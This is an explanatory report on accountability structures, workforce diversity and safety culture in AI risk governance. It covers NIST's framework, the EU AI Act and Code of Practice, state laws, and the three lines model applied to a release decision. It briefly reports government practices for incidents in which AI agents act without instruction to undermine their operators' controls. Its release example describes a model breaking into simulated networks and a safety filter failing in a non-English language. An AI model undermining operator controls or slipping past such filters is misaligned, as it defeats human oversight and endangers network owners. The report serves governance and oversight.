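# Accountability structures, workforce diversity and safety culture in AI risk governance

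## What accountability, diversity and a safety-first culture mean as requirements

Accountability structures, workforce diversity and safety culture are the organisational side of AI risk governance. Engineers who work on AI risk test what a model can do and how it fails, while governance concerns the people around the model. An accountability structure sets out in writing who decides, who checks, who hears about a problem and who answers for an AI risk. Workforce diversity concerns whose knowledge and experience inform those decisions. Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with speed, cost or prestige.

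An AI company might claim that its head of safety can stop a release. A policy giving her that power supports the claim, but it may not specify whether the chief executive can overrule her, whether she sees the test results before the company announces a launch date, or whether engineers need her approval to put the model online. The company's records would help, but twenty releases with no stops could mean either that nothing needed stopping or that she thought she would lose her job for stopping one. Even if she once held a model back for a month, the records may not show whether the delay prevented any harm.

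### The NIST framework

Requirements of this kind come from the GOVERN function of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the US government's standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote at the direction of Congress. The framework is voluntary, so these requirements are not binding. It covers organisations of every size and sector, and it treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be.

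NIST divides the work of managing that risk into four functions. An organisation uses MAP to work out a system's context and possible effects, MEASURE to test and track them, and MANAGE to act on the results. GOVERN covers the policies, roles and culture that the other three depend on. Its six categories and nineteen subcategories each describe a condition that should hold, such as "accountability structures are in place", without prescribing how to achieve it. NIST warns in its *AI RMF Core* (2023), which lists these categories, that the actions are not a checklist, and it lets users choose the categories that suit their resources.

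A companion Playbook gives more practical help, with suggested actions and questions for an organisation to answer in its documentation. In *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, Winters and Fergusson (2023) counted 102 suggested actions for GOVERN alone. These are also optional, and NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few as they like.

Both texts may change. The notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes a revision in progress. Under a White House plan of July 2025, the revision is to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association and eight other trade bodies asked the Commerce Department to keep the core structure, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). They argued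 partly that companies had already invested heavily in implementing it. This suggests that companies use the framework, but the claim comes from their own lobbyists and doesn't show how well the framework works.

The framework addresses both developers and deployers, often in the same sentence. A developer trains or substantially modifies an AI model or system. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or services, as an insurer does when it buys a model to sort claims. One organisation can be both. The distinction matters for accountability because, as NIST notes, developers often have no information about how a system will be used, and deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. A developer's head of safety can stop the release of a model but cannot stop an insurer from applying it to the wrong claims.

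### Accountability: GOVERN 2

GOVERN 2 has three subcategories on accountability structures. Roles and lines of communication should be documented and clear to people throughout the organisation. Staff and partners should be trained for their duties. Executive leadership should take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI.

The most substantial suggestion about roles in NIST's Playbook, on its *Govern* page, is to separate the management of development from the management of testing. In some organisations, testers report through the risk function or directly to executives. NIST reasons that independence counters groupthink and the sunk cost fallacy (the reluctance to abandon work because of the money and effort already put into it) and makes risk work harder to bypass. If the people who test the model report to the manager whose bonus depends on the launch,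 the head of safety may receive the results late or in softened form, which makes her power to stop a release less useful.

An organisation following the Playbook would give engineers one training course and lawyers, compliance staff and auditors another, and would define how anyone can escalate a concern. Its leaders would take executive responsibility by declaring a risk tolerance, meaning how much risk the organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims. NIST adds that some organisations give a designated officer authority, staff and a budget for this work. A risk owner is the person responsible for keeping a given risk within the agreed limits.

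An organisation could adopt every suggestion under GOVERN 2 and still have nobody with the authority to hold back a launch. The framework comes closest to providing that authority in a general passage, where NIST writes that if a system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should cease safely until the organisation can manage the risk. NIST does not say who should make that decision, and it leaves risk tolerance to the organisation, so the organisation also decides what counts as unacceptable. In the Playbook, NIST comes closest under GOVERN 1.7, on retiring old systems. There it asks who receives the concern if someone believes an AI system no longer meets the organisation's ethical framework, and whether that person has authority to "modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI". This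 is a good question, but it concerns a system already in use.

### Diversity and accessibility: GOVERN 3

In GOVERN 3, NIST calls on organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they manage AI risk. Under GOVERN 3.1, a diverse team should inform risk decisions throughout a system's life. NIST's examples of diversity are demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds.

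This definition of diversity is so wide that compliance is hard to judge. A panel of a lawyer, a statistician and a nurse is diverse by discipline even if its members are alike in every other respect. Evidence that teams with mixed disciplines catch more faults would not show that demographically mixed teams do, or the reverse. The word "inform" also makes the requirement weak, because a team can inform a decision by sending a memo that the decision-maker reads and sets aside.

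NIST justifies the requirement by arguing that diverse teams share ideas and assumptions about a technology more openly, which creates opportunities to spot problems. The framework gives no evidence for this empirical claim. The Playbook adds that without commitment from senior leaders, unstated incentives in the organisation can override the benefits of a diverse team. It suggests that organisations hire for a range of disciplines and backgrounds, bring in outside experts to fill gaps, and let staff raise concerns without fear of reprisal. Protection from reprisal may matter most for risk, because a team can't use dissenting views that its members keep to themselves.

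Accessibility means that disabled people can use and take part in an organisation's workplaces, tools and processes. The word appears in the heading of GOVERN 3 but in neither of its subcategories. Two of the Playbook's suggested actions under GOVERN 3.1 mention it. One is to seek outside expertise on accessibility where the organisation lacks its own, and the other is to give staff incentives to work with the existing accessibility and accommodation functions. A more testable requirement would be that a blind risk analyst can read the dashboard that displays the test results. If she can't, she has no real part in the risk decision, even if she is on the staffing chart.

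GOVERN 3.2 covers the division of roles when people work with AI systems. The Playbook recommends distinguishing the people who use a system from those who oversee it, and setting proficiency standards for both. At the insurer, a claims handler acts on the model's scores while a supervisor monitors them for drift. If the insurer tells the handler to "keep an eye on the model" as well, with no extra time or training, it has human oversight in name only.

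### Culture: GOVERN 4

Under GOVERN 4, teams should be "committed to a culture that considers and communicates AI risk". Policies should foster critical thinking and a safety-first mindset (4.1), teams should document and communicate risks and impacts (4.2), and practices should make it possible to run tests, identify incidents and share information (4.3).

To encourage a safety-first mindset, the Playbook recommends "effective challenge", in which experts question important design decisions and have enough authority and standing to change them. NIST offers this partly as a substitute for the three lines model, which smaller organisations may find impractical. That model divides work between those who manage a risk, those who challenge how it is managed, and internal auditors. The edition that Winters and Fergusson numbered also recommends that organisations involve legal, compliance and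 risk staff from the start of system design, and protect insiders who report serious problems. A speak-up channel is a route for such reports that includes protection from retaliation.

For documentation, the same list proposes regular impact assessments, which describe whom a system could harm and how badly, and which are repeated more often if the system changes quickly. For testing and incidents, it proposes guidelines on handling incidents and a policy on when to disclose them publicly. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further for one type of incident. They issued ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents, during training or evaluation, act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the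 steps include confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government.

All of these are policies, documents and procedures, so GOVERN 4 approaches culture almost entirely through structure. That is understandable, because an organisation cannot adopt a mindset the way it adopts a policy. But the people who coined the term "safety culture" were careful to distinguish culture from structure.

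### Safety culture after Chernobyl

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the review meeting that followed the Chernobyl accident. Others began using the term before it had a settled meaning, so INSAG defined it in IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant get, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance".

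The IAEA's 2016 wording refers to "protection and safety" in general and no longer to nuclear plants, according to ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019). In *What is safety culture?*, the British rail safety body RSSB says there is no universal definition and lists several competing ones, from "a safety ethic" to "the way we do things around here".

INSAG usefully splits safety culture into the framework that management sets up (policy, lines of authority, resources, training and reviews) and the attitude of staff at all levels as they work within it. Culture therefore includes the structure that managers can draw on a chart as well as what people do with it. In the company with the powerful head of safety, the structure is her right to stop a release and her line to the board. If a test goes badly two days before launch, with a rival's model already out, the culture shows in whether an engineer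 brings her the result and whether colleagues treat the delay as ordinary work or as disloyalty.

INSAG anticipated that organisations would read its description and reply, "But this is what we do already", so it looked for tangible signs. It asked whether staff follow procedures even when a quicker method exists, whether managers reward safety as well as output, and whether they punish errors in a way that teaches people to hide them. It also wanted staff to report errors that had no apparent consequences, including near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not. It added that commitment becomes visible in the conversation between managers and staff when a plant restarts late for safety reasons. An AI company faces a close equivalent when it delays a release for safety reasons.

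This method assumes that attitudes naturally produce outward signs from which an observer can infer them. But INSAG itself warned that good practices are insufficient if people apply them mechanically, and mechanical practice can produce much of the same paperwork. Questionnaires have a similar problem. They measure safety climate, meaning what staff say about how their employer treats safety. Climate is the measurable surface of culture, and people who fear for their jobs may give reassuring answers.

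### Written, done, effective

INSAG's distinction and NIST's wording are reasons to ask, of any claim about accountability, diversity or culture, whether the practice it describes is written down, whether people follow it, and whether it reduces harm.

Documents show whether a requirement has been written down. Among companies that train the most capable models, the main document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. A deployer such as an insurer is more likely to have an internal policy that outsiders never see. In either case, a reader of the document can also judge its design effectiveness, which is whether a control would work if people carried it out as written. For example, a policy under which the head of safety can stop a release but gets the test results a week after launch has a design flaw that a reader can find without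 checking any records.

Operating effectiveness means whether people carry the control out, and the evidence for it is records over a period. A year of releases, each with the approver's dated decision made after the results arrived, is much stronger evidence than one signed approval. Some industries have begun to specify what evidence would count. In February 2026, a partnership led by the US Treasury concluded its work with a version of the NIST framework for financial firms, which is voluntary like the original. It contains 230 controls and, according to Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide with examples of "effective evidence" that a firm has implemented each one.

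An effect on harm is the hardest of the three to show. A control can be well designed and faithfully operated and still make no difference because the danger lay elsewhere. Showing an effect requires comparing organisations or decisions with and without the control, or tracing a particular incident back to its absence. Nuclear plants at least have agreed indicators, and INSAG pointed to unplanned shutdowns, radiation exposure and the number and severity of significant events. For AI, NIST acknowledges that there is no consensus on robust ways to measure risk and that organisations can game the measures they have. In 2023 it left the evaluation of its own framework to future work. The nine benefits it said users should expect include better processes, clearer go/no-go decisions and an enhanced culture, but not fewer or less severe harms.

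| Claim | Is it written down? | Is it done? | Does it reduce harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head of safety can stop a release | A policy names her, the decisions she controls and anyone who can overrule her | Every release over a year carries her dated decision, and the file shows what she knew at the time | Comparable releases without such a check go wrong more often |
| A diverse team informs risk decisions | The team's terms of reference state which disciplines and backgrounds it needs | Minutes show who attended, what they objected to and what changed as a result | Such teams find more faults in the same system than other teams do |
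| Staff can report problems safely | A speak-up policy forbids retaliation and sets a deadline for a reply | A log shows reports and replies, and the people who reported kept their jobs | Serious incidents become rarer, even if better reporting raises the count at first |

A yes in one column does not guarantee a yes in the next, and a yes can sometimes follow a no. For example, a ten-person company may have no written policy on who can halt a launch, yet everyone there may know that the head of safety can, and she may have done so twice. An outsider would have trouble confirming her authority, and the arrangement might end when she leaves.

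## What laws and codes demand, and what proof they ask for

Unlike the NIST framework, the European Union's AI Act is binding. It requires any company that sells a high-risk AI system after 2 December 2027 to put responsibilities in writing, even if the company has only ten people. A voluntary code of practice explains what the Act means for the most capable models, and California and New York have passed laws for the companies that build those models. These texts are evidence of what an organisation must do and which records it must keep or hand over, but not of whether any organisation complies.

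### Article 17: a written accountability framework

Article 17 applies to "providers" of high-risk AI systems. A system usually counts as high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, credit scoring or pricing life insurance, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Most providers are therefore developers, but a deployer can also be a provider. For example, an insurer is both if it builds its own model for pricing life insurance and uses it in-house.

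A provider must have a quality management system, a documented set of policies, procedures and instructions for complying with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 17* page, which shows the law as amended in July 2026, lists thirteen things the system must cover, including testing, data management, risk management, incident reporting and record-keeping. The thirteenth is an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for each of the others. Small companies may do this on a smaller scale, as long as they keep the rigour that compliance requires.

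The *Quality management system guideline* from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, gives an example of such a framework. It recommends that companies write responsibilities into job descriptions, and it includes a sample table. In the table, a lawyer handles the compliance strategy, a member of the red team or quality-assurance team handles testing, the chief data officer or the system's owner handles risk management, and the quality manager handles incident reports. No row covers the decision to release the system. A provider could therefore complete the table without settling whether the tester can hold back a launch, which is the same gap as in NIST's GOVERN 2.

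These duties were originally due in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and contains the first formal amendments to the Act. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had arrived late. An earlier proposal tied the new start date to the readiness of those standards. The final text has fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

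For most high-risk uses, nobody outside the company has to check the quality management system before the product goes on sale. According to the Omnibus's preamble, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems among the uses the Act lists as high-risk. A company that sells hiring software assesses its own compliance and keeps the documents in case a national authority asks for them. If the authority finds a breach, the fine for a large company can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

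If EU financial law already regulates a bank's or insurer's internal governance, complying with that law counts as having a quality management system, except for the parts on risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting. The insurer with the in-house pricing model may therefore need no separate accountability framework for AI. This could weaken accountability if the insurer's existing governance rules don't cover the people who built the model.

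A technical standard may make the required evidence more concrete. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, another law firm's analysis, describes how an October 2025 draft turns Article 17 into controls that a company can implement and audit. Once the EU adopts the standard and cites it in its Official Journal, a company that follows it will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. But the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, treats "quality" as compliance with the Act's requirements for providers. An auditor who approves such a system will therefore know that the company follows the rules, but will need other evidence to show that fewer people come to harm.

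### Article 4: training without a required result

Article 4 covers far more organisations, because it applies to providers and deployers of any AI system. It concerns AI literacy, the skills and understanding people need to make informed use of AI and recognise the harm it can cause. The original wording, in effect from February 2025, required organisations to take measures to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

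The preamble to the Omnibus justifies the change on the grounds that a stringent duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. The old duty was hardly stringent, given the words "to their best extent", but the change still affects which evidence matters. An authority could previously ask whether the insurer's claims handlers knew enough to notice when the model went wrong, whereas now it can ask whether the insurer took suitable steps to teach them. A&O Shearman call this an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary one, so an insurer that did nothing would still be in breach.

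Article 4 does not specify which records an organisation should keep. Attendance lists and course materials would probably be enough, especially if the course reflected what staff already knew and whom the system affects, since the law requires organisations to consider both. The Commission must publish practical examples, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives, which may in time become the working standard. The Act's scale of fines does not list Article 4, so any penalty depends on national law. Deployers of high-risk systems have firmer duties under Article 26, including human oversight.

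### The Code of Practice for the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and are built into other companies' products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities and could affect the EU on a large scale. The Act presumes such risk for any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These rules are compulsory but brief. The Code of Practice of July 2025 describes in much more detail how a developer can comply.

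Independent experts drafted the Code. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text with a statement from the chapter's chairs. When writing the chapter, the chairs assumed its rules would apply to five to fifteen companies. They warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many well behind the frontier.

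Signing is voluntary. Companies that decline lose the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and must show compliance another way. The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation (Euronews, 2025), but it remains bound by the Act. The chairs expected the Safety and Security chapter to cover fewer than 21 companies, so some signatories probably have no model to which it applies, in which case their signatures mean little for safety governance.

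The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect, and include requesting information, accessing models and ordering recalls. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It enforces the Act and uses the Code to judge whether signatories comply with the Act.

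### Commitment 8: responsibilities, resources and culture

Commitment 8 is the most detailed of these texts on who should be accountable for AI risk. Its first measure requires signatories to define responsibilities at every level of the organisation and describes one arrangement that will normally meet this requirement.

That arrangement is the three lines model with a board committee above it. The committee, such as a risk or audit committee, oversees how the company manages systemic risk. The executives who run research and product development are responsible for the risks their work creates and delegate narrower duties to operational managers. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the risk management process and conducts risk assessments, and must not also run research or product development. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, tells the board whether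 the arrangement is adequate. Smaller companies can simplify it, for example by giving the oversight role to one board member.

The head of safety from the earlier example would be the monitoring executive. The Code protects her by barring the company from also putting her in charge of the product whose launch she is assessing, but it doesn't give her a veto. Under a different measure, signatories may proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict it, withdraw it or keep it off the market as necessary. This is firmer than NIST's advice to stop when risk is unacceptable. But the company writes the criteria and decides whether the model meets them, and it can still leave the final decision to the head of product.

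The second measure requires the company's management bodies to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Information and computing power matter more here than they might in another industry. For example, a safety team with a large budget may be unable to test a model properly if engineers have reserved all the computing power for training the next one. The Code requires these resources to be appropriate to the risk but sets no minimum amounts.

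The third measure requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture", and it gives seven examples of signs that one exists:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff.
- People can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Staff who assess risk have the independence and incentives to do so without bias.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
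- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports.
- The company informs workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year.
- The company does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

An outsider could learn much more from some of these signs than from others. The annual notice could be confirmed in minutes but would show almost nothing about the culture. The survey would be more informative, although it measures safety climate and the Code sets no pass mark, so a company could present it as a success if 60% of staff felt able to speak up. Use of the reporting channel would be better evidence than the survey if the records show what happened after each report. If nobody has used the channel, that is as hard to interpret as a run of releases that nobody stopped.

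The signs are also only examples, joined by "and/or", so a signatory can claim to promote a healthy culture without running a survey. The item on retaliation names specific forms it can take, from dismissal to a hostile work environment, but it concerns information given to the authorities and does not mention problems raised with a manager. The chairs saw a gap here and recommended in their statement that the AI Office set up its own channel for whistleblowers, with anonymous communication and fixed response times.

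Commitment 8 does not mention workforce diversity or accessible workplaces. The Code suggests that companies consult vulnerable groups and other members of the public when studying a model's risks, but this is a way to gather information and gives those consulted no role in the decision. The Act itself mentions diverse development teams in Article 95, as a possible subject for voluntary codes of conduct. High-risk systems must meet EU accessibility rules, but these protect the people who use the product, not the analyst who needs to read the test results. The law demands far more on accountability than on workforce diversity or safety culture.

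### What the AI Office and the public can see

A signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted safety framework within five business days of approving it, and the framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk. The company should also give the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the company must justify its judgement that the risks are acceptable and describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The Code allows the full report to be up to fifteen business days late, but an interim version must still contain this account.

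This helps show whether the head of safety has any real power. If she objected and the chief executive overruled her, a candid account would include that. But the company writes the account, and the Code does not explicitly require signatories to record dissent. The AI Office can check the account by requesting further records, since signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk management.

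Signatories must also assess their own framework at least every twelve months once a model is on the market. They must list any instances in which they failed to follow it, explain why, and plan remedies for any failure that could happen again. This is the Code's clearest demand for evidence of operating effectiveness, because a company can't meet it just by producing the policy. The evidence is weaker, though, because the company judges itself. The measure on notifying the AI Office covers the framework and its updates but does not mention these assessments, so the AI Office may have to ask for them.

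The public gets much less information. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. Outsiders who want to know how a company made a release decision may have to rely on the AI Office to ask.

The Code's rules on serious incidents come closest to requiring evidence about harm. After such an incident, the developer must investigate the causes and report any failures of its "systemic risk mitigations", which the glossary defines to include governance measures, among them Commitment 8. Read literally, the rules would require a developer whose model helped to cause a death to consider whether unclear responsibilities or a silenced warning contributed. The findings would be evidence about whether governance prevents harm, but they would come from the company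 under scrutiny, and only after the harm had occurred.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. It applies most fully to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows the rest of the framework. Developers must review it every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. The law also protects staff who report serious dangers.

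SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable, but it does not prescribe a board committee, an independent risk executive or a staff survey. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

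This approach can reward vague promises. A company that promises not to launch any model without the head of safety's written approval clearly breaches its framework if it does so, but it is hard to say what would breach a promise that leaders will consider safety advice as appropriate. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend the vaguer wording. Publication encourages firmer commitments, because customers, journalists and prospective employees can see which companies have made them.

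New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar model. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties for failing to report or making false statements, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states can therefore punish a company that publishes nothing or lies, but neither specifies how much power its safety staff should have.

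Developers can write one framework for both the EU and the US. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53. It has headings for responsibilities, resources and a healthy risk culture. A shared template makes frameworks easier to compare, but it also makes it easier for a company to fill in every heading without changing how it works.

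### Flexible wording and enforcement

These texts use words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate" throughout, for good reasons. A board risk committee makes sense at Google but not much sense at a start-up with two directors. Testing methods also change faster than legislators can amend a law, so a rule that named today's best test could soon require companies to run an obsolete one. The Code's introduction says that if a developer finds a more efficient method that is at least as safe, others should consider adopting it. Detailed rules also encourage the mechanical compliance that INSAG warned about in nuclear plants.

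One objection to the word "appropriate" is that nobody can enforce a requirement without knowing what would breach it. Stelling and colleagues make this point about companies' own frameworks, which often qualify major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "as appropriate". They accept that such discretion may be pragmatic when the science is uncertain, but argue that it limits what outsiders can assess before a risk materialises. The Code has the same problem, although it gives the AI Office some basis for enforcement by defining "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. To prove that a safety team's computing budget was inappropriate, the AI Office would still need to know how much testing the model required, possibly better than the developer does.

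That takes expertise, so flexible rules need a stronger regulator than rigid ones do. The chairs doubted that the AI Office had enough expertise. In 2025 they supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people, and they described its existing staff as excellent but few and constantly busy with urgent deadlines.

The objection is much weaker where a text specifies an action, a person or a deadline. Anyone with access to the records can tell whether a framework reached the AI Office within five days, or whether the monitoring executive also runs product development. The objection is strongest for risk culture, where a company can choose its own indicators and interpret them favourably. A sensible compromise, which the Code partly achieves, would let companies choose their methods but set what they must record. For example, a company could decide who approves a release, but would have to name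 that person and keep a dated record of the decision with any objections attached.

Even if these rules were perfectly enforceable, they would mostly produce documents. Article 17 also requires companies to test and monitor their AI systems, but the results don't show whether the accountability framework made those systems any safer.

| Text | In effect | What counts as proof | Who sees it | Proof of less harm |
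|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 17 | December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products | Written procedures and an allocation of responsibilities | National authorities on request, and outside assessors for some systems | None |
| AI Act, Article 4 | February 2025, softened in July 2026 | Not specified, though training records would probably do | National authorities | None, nor proof that staff learned anything |
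| EU Code, Commitment 8 | AI Office enforcement of the underlying rules since August 2026 | The framework, an account of each release decision, a yearly self-assessment and records of key decisions | The AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary | Only through the investigation of serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | A published framework, and conduct that matches it | The public and state authorities | None |
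| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety protocols and incident reports | The public and state authorities | None |

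## How responsibility passes from the model team to the board

The EU Code describes a structure for developers with three lines of responsibility under a board committee. This structure was common in other industries long before anyone applied it to AI. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% reported that their organisation followed the three lines model. Schuett (2022) cites this survey in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* and proposes how developers such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could adopt the model. When he wrote, none of the large technology companies or smaller research labs appeared to have done so, although the large companies had internal auditors.

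Schuett is mainly concerned that risks can go unmanaged because nobody is responsible for them, because two teams each assume the other is handling them, or because the responsible person lacks the time or expertise. The three lines model is meant to make someone responsible for each risk and have someone else challenge how they manage it.

### The three lines

The first line consists of the people who build the model. They identify its risks, estimate how likely and severe they are, reduce them, and tell the board how much risk remains. A research lead is responsible for one project, a manager for a whole research area, and an executive such as the chief technology officer for all of the research. Schuett advises against splitting the executive's responsibility between several people, because each would then feel less responsible.

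The second line is the risk function, which supports the model team and challenges its work. It supplies legal and technical expertise, drafts policies, and monitors how well the team manages risk. A chief risk officer normally leads it and reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Schuett found that risk teams at large technology companies mostly dealt with threats to the business, such as lawsuits. He would widen their remit to cover harm to society rather than create a separate AI risk team, which could blur who is responsible for what.

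Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of both the model team and the risk function and reports directly to the board. Most directors work part-time and learn about the company from the executives they are supposed to oversee, so they need someone inside the company who does not answer to those executives. Internal auditors can inspect records, look for ways to get around a policy, or hire a red team, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. They can also commission outside auditors, but Schuett thinks outsiders should supplement internal audit, not replace it. Outsiders may lack context, the company may not want to show them confidential research, and their audits usually cover only one point in time.

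The board delegates the work, receives the reports, and can replace the chief executive.

### One release decision

Suppose a developer has built a model that can write and run its own code, and has announced a launch on 1 June. The obvious danger is that someone will use the model to break into computer networks.

The research lead's team tests the model on forty simulated networks. The model breaks into three, but the company's filter would have blocked all three attempts. The research lead concludes in her risk assessment that the remaining risk is within the board's limit. The chief technology officer, who is the risk owner, signs the assessment.

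The head of safety, who runs the risk function, asks how the team tested the filter and learns that every test request was in English. Her staff repeat the test in five other languages, and the filter fails in one of them. On 28 May she writes an objection and asks for a two-week delay.

In the standard three lines model, the risk function advises and challenges but does not decide. Schuett applies this distinction to lawyers, placing them in the risk function if they only advise and in the first line if they are responsible for compliance. A company that wants its head of safety to be able to stop a release must therefore give her that power separately. Suppose the company requires her signature for every model launch and allows only the chief executive to overrule her. He must put his decision in writing and send a copy to the board's risk committee before the launch.

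| Person | Part in the release | Can they stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Runs the tests and writes the risk assessment | No, but she can refuse to sign off her own tests |
| Chief technology officer | Approves the assessment and answers for the risk | Yes |
| Head of safety | Challenges the assessment and writes the objection | Yes, unless the chief executive overrules her |
| Chief executive | Settles the disagreement in writing | Yes |
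| Board risk committee | Hears about the objection and the decision before launch | Yes, by instructing the chief executive |
| Head of internal audit | Checks afterwards whether everyone followed the procedure, and tells the board | No |

The chief executive overrules the head of safety on 30 May. The committee now has two days to read her objection and decide whether to intervene. If it meets only once a quarter and has no procedure for urgent business, it has little power to stop the launch. Internal audit later reviews the year's releases. One override may have been reasonable, but if the auditors find that the chief executive overruled her on six of the eight releases, the board should conclude that her veto has little practical effect.

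The veto could also make testing less careful, because a model team that needs her signature for every release may start to treat safety as her job. Her approval therefore must not relieve the chief technology officer of responsibility for the risk.

### Why the layers can fail together

The head of safety found the problem because her staff could run their own tests. If she had only read the risk assessment, she would have believed the filter worked. The internal auditors would have found a complete file, and the board would have received an accurate summary of an inadequate test. Schuett mentions the criticism that, under the three lines model, the risk function may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

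Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of serious faults, and a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely. The share of faults that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 0.8%. Out of 1,000 serious faults, 8 would get through, which is why it is tempting to add layers.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all three checks rely on the same faulty report, in which case they all miss the fault. The other 90% of the time they work independently, as before. The share that gets through is

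0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.1072,

or about 10.7%. That is 107 faults out of 1,000, roughly thirteen times as many, and the shared report accounts for 100 of them.

A fourth check that relied on the same report would barely help, since 101 faults would still get through. Cutting the chance of a faulty shared report from 10% to 5% would reduce that number to 58. The percentages are invented, but reducing shared errors helps more than adding another check unless shared errors are extremely rare. A developer with money for one more safeguard would often do better to give the head of safety her own computing budget than to hire another person to read the research lead's assessment.

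### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that commits each company to four layers of controls and audits. It is voluntary. As National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains, it sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers, which correspond roughly to parts of the three lines model:

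- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, as well as models that hack into systems. This is mostly work for the first line.
- An internal team ensures that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. This is closest to the risk function.
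- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. In the three lines model, external auditors stand outside the company's own three lines.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports and ensures that the company fixes problems. This is the board's role in the three lines model.

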